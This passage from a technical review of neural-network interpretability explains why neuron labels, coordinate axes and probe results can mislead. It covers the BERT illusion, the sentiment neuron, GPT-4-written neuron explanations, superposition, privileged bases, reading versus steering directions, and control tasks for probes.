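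The neuron may also fail to fire on words that fit its label. Suppose the same corpus contains 6,000 names of months, so that the neuron does not fire on 4,500 of them. If we treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires, its precision (the share of predicted firings that occur) is 1,500 out of 6,000, or 25%. Its recall (the share of actual firings that it predicts) is 1,500 out of 10,000, or 15%. We cannot estimate either number from the top 100 examples.

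A defender of the label could fairly argue that strong activations deserve more weight, because they add more to what the later layers receive. If the neuron's activation averages 8 on months and 1 on everything else, months supply 12,000 of a total activation of 20,500, or 59%, which supports the label much better than 15% does. But switching off the "month neuron" will still disturb the network on 8,500 tokens that have nothing to do with months.

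Some researchers generate an ideal input for a neuron instead of searching for an existing one, but the result may look nothing like the inputs that activate the neuron. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random noise. A program that generates this neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square.

Leavitt and Morcos also warn that memorable examples encourage readers to assume that the neuron handles a clearly separate part of the task and that its behaviour is typical of the network. Top-activating examples are not evidence for either assumption, because they show only which inputs activate a neuron most, not how the network uses its output.

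### One BERT neuron and four datasets

A label that fits every strong activation in one dataset may not fit those in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this when they tried to confirm their own labels in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They took 624,712 sentences from four sources and computed BERT's final-layer vector for each one at the text's opening marker, which researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. Then they looked at the ten sentences with the highest value on a given coordinate.

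The sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have seen a consistent set of examples and labeled the neuron with confidence.

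Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-activating or random. Both people found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons but only 4 of 29 random sets, so the patterns were real. But they also found one for 27 of 33 randomly chosen directions. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The labelling procedure did no better on neurons than on random directions, which serve the same purpose here as the random networks in the earlier tests. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mostly by geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. The four datasets also occupy separate regions of the space, so the same direction leads to a different neighbourhood in each. The common theme therefore comes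 from the neighbourhood and may have little to do with the neuron. Some of the effect also came from the labellers. One found patterns in 56% of the directions, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

The finding has limits. These "neurons" are coordinates of a sentence vector and have no nonlinear function of their own, so there was less reason to expect them to represent single concepts than there is with neurons inside an MLP. Some patterns also held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often common words appeared in sentences at different levels of a neuron's activation. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the count rose or fell steadily with activation in all four datasets, a far larger share than chance would produce.

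*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some neurons may escape the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one specific next token, which should behave more consistently than neurons in general. Its examples come from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's top examples span at least two of them. This is a better check than using a single dataset, but still a weak one, given how many patterns one BERT coordinate could show across four datasets.

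### The sentiment neuron

A famous neuron label in language research rested on much better evidence than a list of the examples that activated the neuron most. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's final state to separate positive reviews from negative ones, and one unit contributed far more than the rest. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

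Radford and colleagues found that the unit's values across the whole set of reviews formed two clearly separate groups, one positive and one negative. They also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. The network produced positive reviews when the value was 1 and negative ones when it was −1, although some of the negative reviews included positive sentences.

Using all 4,096 units improved accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points over using the single unit. This shows only that the other 4,095 units add little once that unit is available. They could still contain the same information, so the small gap was weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that almost everything the model retained about sentiment was in that one unit.

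Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training the classifier without the sentiment neuron. Its accuracy, in per cent, was as follows on four sets of reviews:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
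| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered performance by at most 0.66 points, and on one dataset it made no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most of them outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. Using 100 units gives those classifiers an advantage, but the result still refutes the idea that nearly all the information is in one neuron.

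However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs and left the language model intact. Their results therefore don't contradict the finding that fixing the neuron's value changes what the model writes. The neuron carries sentiment and influences the text, but other units carry sentiment too.

The word "sentiment" also needs qualification. Radford and colleagues described the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, and the network's final state depended heavily on how a text ended. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of each test sentence from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the accuracy of the classifier that used all 4,096 units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%.

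### Selective neurons and important neurons

It seems natural to expect that a network depends most on its most selective neurons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. For each unit they computed

selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂),

where *μ*₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and *μ*₂ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the network's performance suffered.

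A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much harm removing it would do. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network that classified handwritten digits and −0.428 in one that classified small photographs. In the second network, removing more selective units tended to do less harm, although early layers accounted for most of this effect. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective single units may be misleading. They noted that the result agreed with recent neuroscience, where researchers had decoded tasks accurately from populations of individually unselective cells. They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, such as "cat", and not for features, such as fur.

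Zhou and colleagues replied within months. They repeated the ablations on a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, but also measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and 23 points on youth hostels. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

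The two sets of results are compatible. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so overall accuracy barely reflects what a specialised unit does. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity does not predict the loss in overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the loss in the worst-affected class. Some class must always be the worst affected, so chance explains part of these losses. But the affected classes were the ones the unit's top images would suggest, and chance would not produce that match.

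These results support the claim that the unit helps the network recognise bedrooms. They don't establish that the unit responds only to beds, or that the network has no other way to recognise bedrooms. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average, so much of the network's ability to recognise the class depended on other units.

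Ablation evidence on both sides can show only what happens when a trained network loses a unit, not whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos point this out in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), and they therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. These networks performed about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better.

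### Labels written by GPT-4

Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so researchers have used language models to do it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 received excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation such as "years, specifically four-digit years".

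*Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), explains how the team scored these labels. GPT-4 received only the label and had to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This was a clear improvement on the older practice because a label could fail the test.

Most of the labels failed. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of 0.15, and a correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of 0.718 would be higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons. OpenAI's announcement counted over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which is well under 1% of the total. Scores were also lower in later layers and in larger models.

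OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations score poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting. A neuron may be polysemantic, or it may represent a concept for which people have no word. The labels also describe only which inputs activate a neuron, so a neuron that fires on full stops would get the same label whether it signals that the next word needs a capital letter or counts sentences. Because a label describes a correlation, even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

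Others repeated the result with less care. OpenAI wrote that, according to GPT-4, the high-scoring explanations accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says these neurons have explanations that account for "most of their behavior". This wording drops the restriction to strong activations, which is the same step that makes labels from top examples unreliable.

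### Testing the labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 labels chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each label, they used GPT-3.5 to produce words and phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered that text.

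Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so the neurons did not fire on about a third of the text that fit their labels, and about half of their firings were on text outside the label. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in the test sentences, and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Within this top group, higher GPT-4 scores did not go with better results, although the range of scores was too narrow for that to mean much.

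Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron fires only on "2000". OpenAI's score used five excerpts with strong activations, which would all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random ones does. The label would nearly always get a perfect score, even though half of it is wrong. The research group EleutherAI makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, especially for units that fire rarely.

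The test was stricter in one respect than OpenAI's claim required, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing, while OpenAI had only claimed to describe strong activations. The low recall is therefore less damaging than it looks. The failure to activate on "Thursday" is harder to excuse. Many labels are also vague, with more than 30% containing the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether a neuron for "pizza and related food items" should activate on "tomato".

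The second test was whether the neurons affect what the model does. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a set of neurons represents the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues built tasks of this kind for numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, and swapped the neurons whose labels matched the concept. On most tasks this had about as much effect as swapping the same number of random neurons. Swapping number neurons had more effect than swapping random ones, but far less than swapping neurons the team picked by directly measuring how well their activations tracked the concept.

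Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. That alone does not show that the neurons carry no information, since a network that stores several copies of the same information can give the same answer after one copy changes. The comparison between groups of equal size is stronger evidence, and it means that the labels would have been almost no help to someone trying to edit how GPT-2 XL handles verbs or places.

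### Neurons that come close to one concept

Some neuron labels may still be right. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that could be labeled accurately. They started from concepts instead of neurons. For each of more than 100 features, they trained a probe that could use only a few neurons, or only one in the strictest version, then tested it on new text with and without the feature. A neuron that also fires on unrelated text does badly on this test, even if its top examples fit the label well.

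"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports neurons in the middle layers that seem to respond to one kind of context, such as Python code. In the early layers, many neurons responded to many unrelated words and phrases, and the model represented a compound such as "social security" through a combination of them. Labeling a neuron with a single concept is therefore more likely to be accurate in the middle layers than in the early ones.

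Gurnee and colleagues still wrote that these context features are only "seemingly" in monosemantic neurons, and that their methods could not settle whether they are. The result depends on which texts the researcher uses for comparison. If the comparison texts for "politician" are random words, a neuron that fires on every person's name will look like a politician neuron. So will a neuron that fires on anything political, if the comparison texts are the names of other people. Averaging activation over whole passages could likewise make a neuron for French nouns look like a neuron for French. Researchers must also judge how many related things count as one concept.

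Since then the default assumption has largely reversed. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey lists the polysemanticity of neurons among the field's foundational concepts and treats features as the units of representation. Much of the labelling effort has moved to the learned directions of sparse autoencoders, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found much easier to interpret than neurons. Some researchers still study neurons, for example to find which ones a multilingual model uses for several languages and which for only one, and they check their findings with probes and ablations.

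Leavitt and Morcos suggested in 2020 how to test a neuron label well. If a neuron represents curves and the network needs it, removing it should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and removing a neuron more selective for curves should reduce accuracy further. The researcher should also remove a direction, meaning a combination of neurons, that represents curves. If that reduces accuracy more than removing any single neuron does, the network relies more on the combination, and the single neuron was the wrong unit to label.

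## Confusing coordinate axes with feature directions

A researcher who labels neuron 221 assumes that coordinate 221 is worth labeling. Every activation vector has coordinates, whether or not the network processes them differently from other directions in the space. If it doesn't, the coordinate axes are an arbitrary place to look for features, and even if it does, the features may lie along other directions.

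### Rotating an activation without changing the output

Suppose one layer produces the activation *h* and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix *W*. Let *R* be any rotation and *R*ᵀ the rotation that undoes it. If we change the first layer's weights so that it produces *Rh*, and replace *W* with *WR*ᵀ, the next layer computes

(*WR*ᵀ)(*Rh*) = *W*(*R*ᵀ*R*)*h* = *Wh*.

The old and new networks give the same output for every input, even though the coordinates between the two layers have changed. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the same argument about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input, but allow any invertible matrix *M* instead of a rotation, with *M*⁻¹ applied to the weights that follow. So "coordinate 7 stands for French" could be true of one network and false of another that behaves identically.

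Treating coordinate axes as feature directions can mislead researchers. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents "French" along (1, 1)/√2 and "legal text" along (1, −1)/√2. These directions are at right angles, so the features do not overlap. A French recipe might have the activation (1, 1), an English contract (1, −1), and a French contract their sum, (2, 0). The first coordinate is positive for all three texts, so a researcher who looked only at that coordinate would call it polysemantic. The second coordinate is 1 for the recipe, −1 for the English contract, and 0 for the French contract, even though the French contract has both features.

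Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns one axis with each feature, so both coordinates become monosemantic. The layer has two features and two dimensions, so a polysemantic coordinate does not by itself show that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

### When the axes are special

The rotation argument works only if the step between the layers is purely linear. ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate the activation by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The result depends on the axes, so the layer has a privileged basis.

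This encourages features to line up with the axes, because a feature with its own neuron can also have its own threshold. But it does not force them to, since ReLU leaves (1, 1) unchanged and a network could keep "French" on the diagonal as long as the next layer adds the two neurons together. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore treats a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

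### Neurons compared with random directions

If training lines features up with neurons, neurons should be easier to interpret than random directions in the same layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found no such difference in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They studied AlexNet, which classifies photographs, and a network that classifies handwritten digits. They collected the held-out images that produced the highest values for single neurons, then did the same for random combinations of neurons. In both cases, the images within each set resembled one another. One random direction, for instance, picked out digits with a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the space as a whole, rather than the individual neurons, carries the meaning.

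However, they judged the images by eye and looked only at the strongest activations. When Bolukbasi and colleagues later tested BERT, random directions also did as well as neurons. A test that nearly every direction passes cannot show whether some directions are better than others.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used a stricter measure. They applied the region-matching procedure described above to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the area shared by its most active regions and the concept's labelled regions was more than 4% of the area they covered together. A random rotation of the layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

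The rotated layer was about as useful to the network. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above it, accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. They also found cases that help explain the earlier result. In one, the top images for a rotated "head" detector looked very consistent, but across the whole dataset the detector matched heads less well than the best single unit did.

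A 4% overlap is a lenient standard, and the list contains only concepts that people thought to label. But both limitations apply equally before and after the rotation, so the drop is good evidence that the axes of this layer are special. The alignment also depended on how the network was trained. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, left accuracy about the same but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the axes rotate more freely as the network learns.

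### More features than dimensions

A rotation solved the problem of the French contract, but no rotation can give every feature its own axis if a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows that small networks can learn to do this. Its input is a list *x* of *n* feature values. Each value is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover it:

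*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Column *i* of *W*, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction for feature *i*, and *b* is a list of learned constants. Training minimises the squared error in each feature, weighted by an importance *I*ᵢ.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represents depends on how sparse they are. If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and ignores the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, which point to the corners of a pentagon.

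The pentagon works well as long as only one feature is active. Suppose that feature has the value 1 and all five directions have length 1. Reading along the two neighbouring directions, 72 degrees away, gives 0.31 instead of zero, and reading along the two far ones, 144 degrees away, gives −0.81. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a negative constant in *b* cancels the 0.31. The constant also reduces the output for the active feature, but longer vectors can make up for this.

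If two features that are 144 degrees apart are both active, reading along either of them gives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while reading along the absent feature between them gives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The network would recover the wrong feature. If each feature is active half the time, two or more of the five are active in 81% of inputs. If each is active a tenth of the time, this happens in only 8% of inputs, and the benefit of representing three extra features can outweigh the occasional error.

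ReLU is essential to this trade. Without it, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ)².

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference between directions that are not at right angles. A linear network never reduces its loss by representing more features than it has dimensions. With ReLU, negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active, which is why the toy networks tend to arrange features in opposite pairs. In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, so it represented about 60 features.

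These results prove that superposition can happen and explain why sparse features encourage it. *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges that it is much less certain how far they apply to a language model. The researchers chose the toy network's features, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's features to count. The toy networks also give a reason not to assume that every learned direction matches a concept. When two features *a* and *b* always occur together and there is room for only one, the network represents (*a* + *b*)/√2 and drops the difference between them, so the direction represents neither feature alone.

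### Unexpected special axes in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers had found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any others. These outliers are unexpected because the rotation argument seems to apply to a transformer's residual stream, which layers read from and write to through weight matrices. Without a privileged basis, a large feature should be spread over all the coordinates, each receiving about 1/√*d* of its size in a stream of *d* dimensions, or about 3% with 1,280 dimensions.

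In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause of unusually large coordinates in the residual stream. In a model with 200 million parameters, they found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once. They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. If every feature lies along a random direction, the coordinates should follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

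One possible cause was layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. The team replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, and the extreme values remained. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss, so the model did not depend on its axes for precision.

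The team then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, and it performed as well as the original. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their own computation. This suggested that the cause was Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah called this conclusion provisional. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports it with a small model of 12 million parameters, which reproduced the extreme coordinates when trained with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't scale updates this way.

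The rotation argument was correct about which functions a transformer can compute, but people had used it to predict what training would produce. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a coordinate represents a concept because its values are extreme. The rotated models did equally well without special axes in the residual stream, which suggests that the axes are a side effect of training that the model doesn't need.

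### Reading a feature and writing it

A researcher who does not assume that features align with coordinate axes can still choose the wrong direction, because a feature can have two. The activation moves along one when the feature changes, and a probe or a later layer can best read the feature along the other. *Toy Models of Superposition* avoids this problem by using the same matrix for both directions, but they can differ in a real network.

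Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the difference with two measurement channels on a brain. The first records a signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

*x*₁ = *s* + *d*, *x*₂ = *d*.

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best readout has the weights (1, −1). Raising *s* by 1 changes the measurements by (1, 0), so the second channel contains none of the signal, and its weight only cancels the heartbeat. Somebody who took the weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that it is equally strong in both channels. Haufe and colleagues warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue.

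Suppose we try to change the signal by adding the reading direction, (1, −1), to the measurements. This has the same effect as raising *s* by 2 and lowering *d* by 1, so it also changes the disturbance, which we meant to leave alone.

The irrelevant channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best reader gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

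Haufe and colleagues derived a formula that converts a reader *w* into the pattern *a* that the signal leaves in the data. For a single signal it is

*a* ∝ Σ*w*,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements. In the heartbeat example, if *s* and *d* are independent, multiplying Σ by (1, −1) gives (variance of *s*, 0), which points along (1, 0) as it should. The formula also shows when the distinction disappears. If the channels are uncorrelated and vary equally, Σ only rescales *w*, and the two directions are the same. Activations in a neural network are rarely that simple. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) repeats the two-channel example and notes that the problem extends to common methods for explaining machine-learning models.

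The two directions can be nearly perpendicular. If the heartbeat is ten times stronger in the first channel, so that *x*₁ = *s* + 10*d*, the best reader becomes (1, −10), which is 84 degrees from the signal's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the directions can be nearly perpendicular in general, but that they must be closely aligned if both vectors have lengths near 1. The example is consistent with this, since its reader has a length of about 10.

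#### Evidence from image and language models

Researchers on image networks often represent a concept by the weights of a linear classifier that separates images with the concept from images without it. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared these weights with the difference between the two groups' average activations, which is what Haufe's approach gives for a yes-or-no label. They added concepts to images, for example by putting a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or brightening X-rays of hands, so that they could measure the true direction from the change in the same image's activation. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, the difference in averages was closer to the true direction, while the classifier's weights separated the two groups better.

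Language models show a similar split. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters. They compared directions for probing and for steering, which means adding a direction to the activation to change what the model does. Their candidates came from one formula,

*w*(*λ*) ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹Δ*μ*,

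where Δ*μ* is the difference in averages, Σ is now the covariance within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. With a small *λ* the formula adjusts strongly for the covariance, as a good reader must, and with a very large one it returns Δ*μ*. A direction could seem to steer well just by disturbing the model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared steering effects at a fixed amount of change to the model's predictions on unrelated text.

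For both concepts and in every model, the best direction for reading the concept was not the best for steering it. Steering worked better with a direction closer to the difference in averages in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept tested. For sentiment, however, a direction partway along the range had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the difference in averages, although this advantage shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched. The difference in averages also picks up anything else that separates the two groups. If the true statements in a dataset are longer, the difference will partly reflect length.

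If adding a probe's direction doesn't change a model's behaviour, the model may still use the feature. The researcher may have added the direction used to read the feature rather than the one needed to change it.

### Features that need more than one direction

Much of this work assumes that an activation is a sum of features, each with one direction and a strength. Black and colleagues object that this picture misses some effects of strength, so direction alone doesn't determine what an activation does. In a linear network, doubling an activation doubles its effect. But if a later neuron computes ReLU(*z* − 2), an activation that gives *z* = 1 leaves it off, while one three times as large in the same direction turns it on.

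Some features also seem to need several dimensions. Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at the top of a circle of radius 1, Tuesday and Sunday both have a height of 0.62. They have the same value along Monday's direction, so a second dimension is needed to tell them apart.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which a model counts the characters in a line of text. The count lies on a curve in a six-dimensional space. The researchers found ten features, each active over part of the count's range, and could reconstruct the curve well from the two or three active at a time. Somebody who labelled these features one by one would mistake one quantity for ten concepts. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) adds that attention heads twist the curve to compare the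 count with the width of the line, so the curve's shape is part of the computation.

A single linear probe is also limited when the representation is curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how a language model represents its estimate of the average of a distribution. Because the representation was curved, no single direction was valid across the whole range of values, but a set of linear probes, each for a different part of the range, described it very well.

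But a curve drawn through a few points can also mislead. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether positions between two days on the weekday circle are meaningful to a model. They averaged the activations for each day in Llama-3.1-8B, fitted a smooth ring through the seven averages, and moved an early-layer activation around it at a constant speed. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. The output changed more smoothly when they moved a late-layer activation, but by then the model is mostly preparing its output.

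Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early or late hour shifts a day towards its neighbour on the ring, which suggested that positions between days might represent the time. Gupta and colleagues found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, though neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. Moving the activation along the ring barely affected the hour the model predicted, but moving it the same distance off the ring, in the direction that separates late hours from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

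In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the weekday activations also formed seven clusters, with mostly empty space between them. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This undermines the idea that the weekday variable is continuous, but the circle still spans a plane, so the week doesn't reduce to a single direction. A character count has many more possible values and could still be continuous.

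In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the simpler picture, in which every activation is a sum of a few directions from one large fixed collection. They prove that if such a collection exists, then under certain conditions no other collection could describe the same activations with as few directions. The proof doesn't show that the collection exists, so they tested predictions that follow from the theory. One was that sparse autoencoders of different sizes, trained on the same data, should find many of the same features. In two models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the features in an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger autoencoders, the largest of which had about 131,000. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a method that finds the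 directions of greatest variation.

This is evidence against the view that such features are arbitrary products of the dictionary's size. It doesn't show whether they are separate features or pieces of a curved one, because a dictionary could divide the same curve the same way each time.

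## Treating what a probe can read as what the model uses

To train a probe, researchers leave the model's weights unchanged, run labelled text through the model and record the activation *h* at one layer for each word or sentence. They then fit a classifier that predicts the label from *h*. A linear probe computes one score per label,

scores = *Ah* + *b*,

and picks the label with the highest score, so training sets only the numbers in *A* and *b*. A multilayer probe is a small neural network that can combine the coordinates of *h* in more complicated ways. Researchers score either kind by its accuracy on new text, usually next to the accuracy of always guessing the commonest label.

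In the earlier example, a probe reads grammatical number from layer 5 with 95% accuracy. Concluding from this that the model uses number to choose its verbs conflates three claims. The information is present if any function of the activation recovers it, easy to read if a simple function does, and used by the model only if changing it would change the output.

The accuracy supports the first two claims. We learn very little from presence alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Success with a linear probe is more informative, because such a probe can do little computation of its own and the next layer could read the information just as easily, though it may not. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, *u*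 and *v*, and the rest of the model depends only on *u*. If *v* is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, a probe can reach 100% accuracy, but changing *v* will never affect the model's choice of verb form.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that recognises words from their activations can memorise a tag for each. To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 in the real task, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The model had no reason to encode these tags, so a probe could learn them only by memorising. They defined a probe's selectivity (unrelated to the selectivity of a neuron) as

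selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model, using newspaper text with hand-marked parts of speech. The results for its first layer, in per cent, were as follows:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
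| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it was almost as accurate on random tags as on real ones. Its small advantage may therefore come from the probe rather than from anything ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer helped a good deal, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not do so reliably.

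Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. Several earlier papers had found part of speech easier to read from the first layer than from the second, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first, at 97.2% against 96.6%. But its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess the tag whether or not that layer represents parts of speech any better.

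High accuracy on the control task shows that a probe can memorise, but it doesn't show that the probe did so on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also argues that the control hardly resembles language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control, so the ideal probe for the control is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based method scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it the least selective method compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe, so whatever the probe memorises adds to the total.

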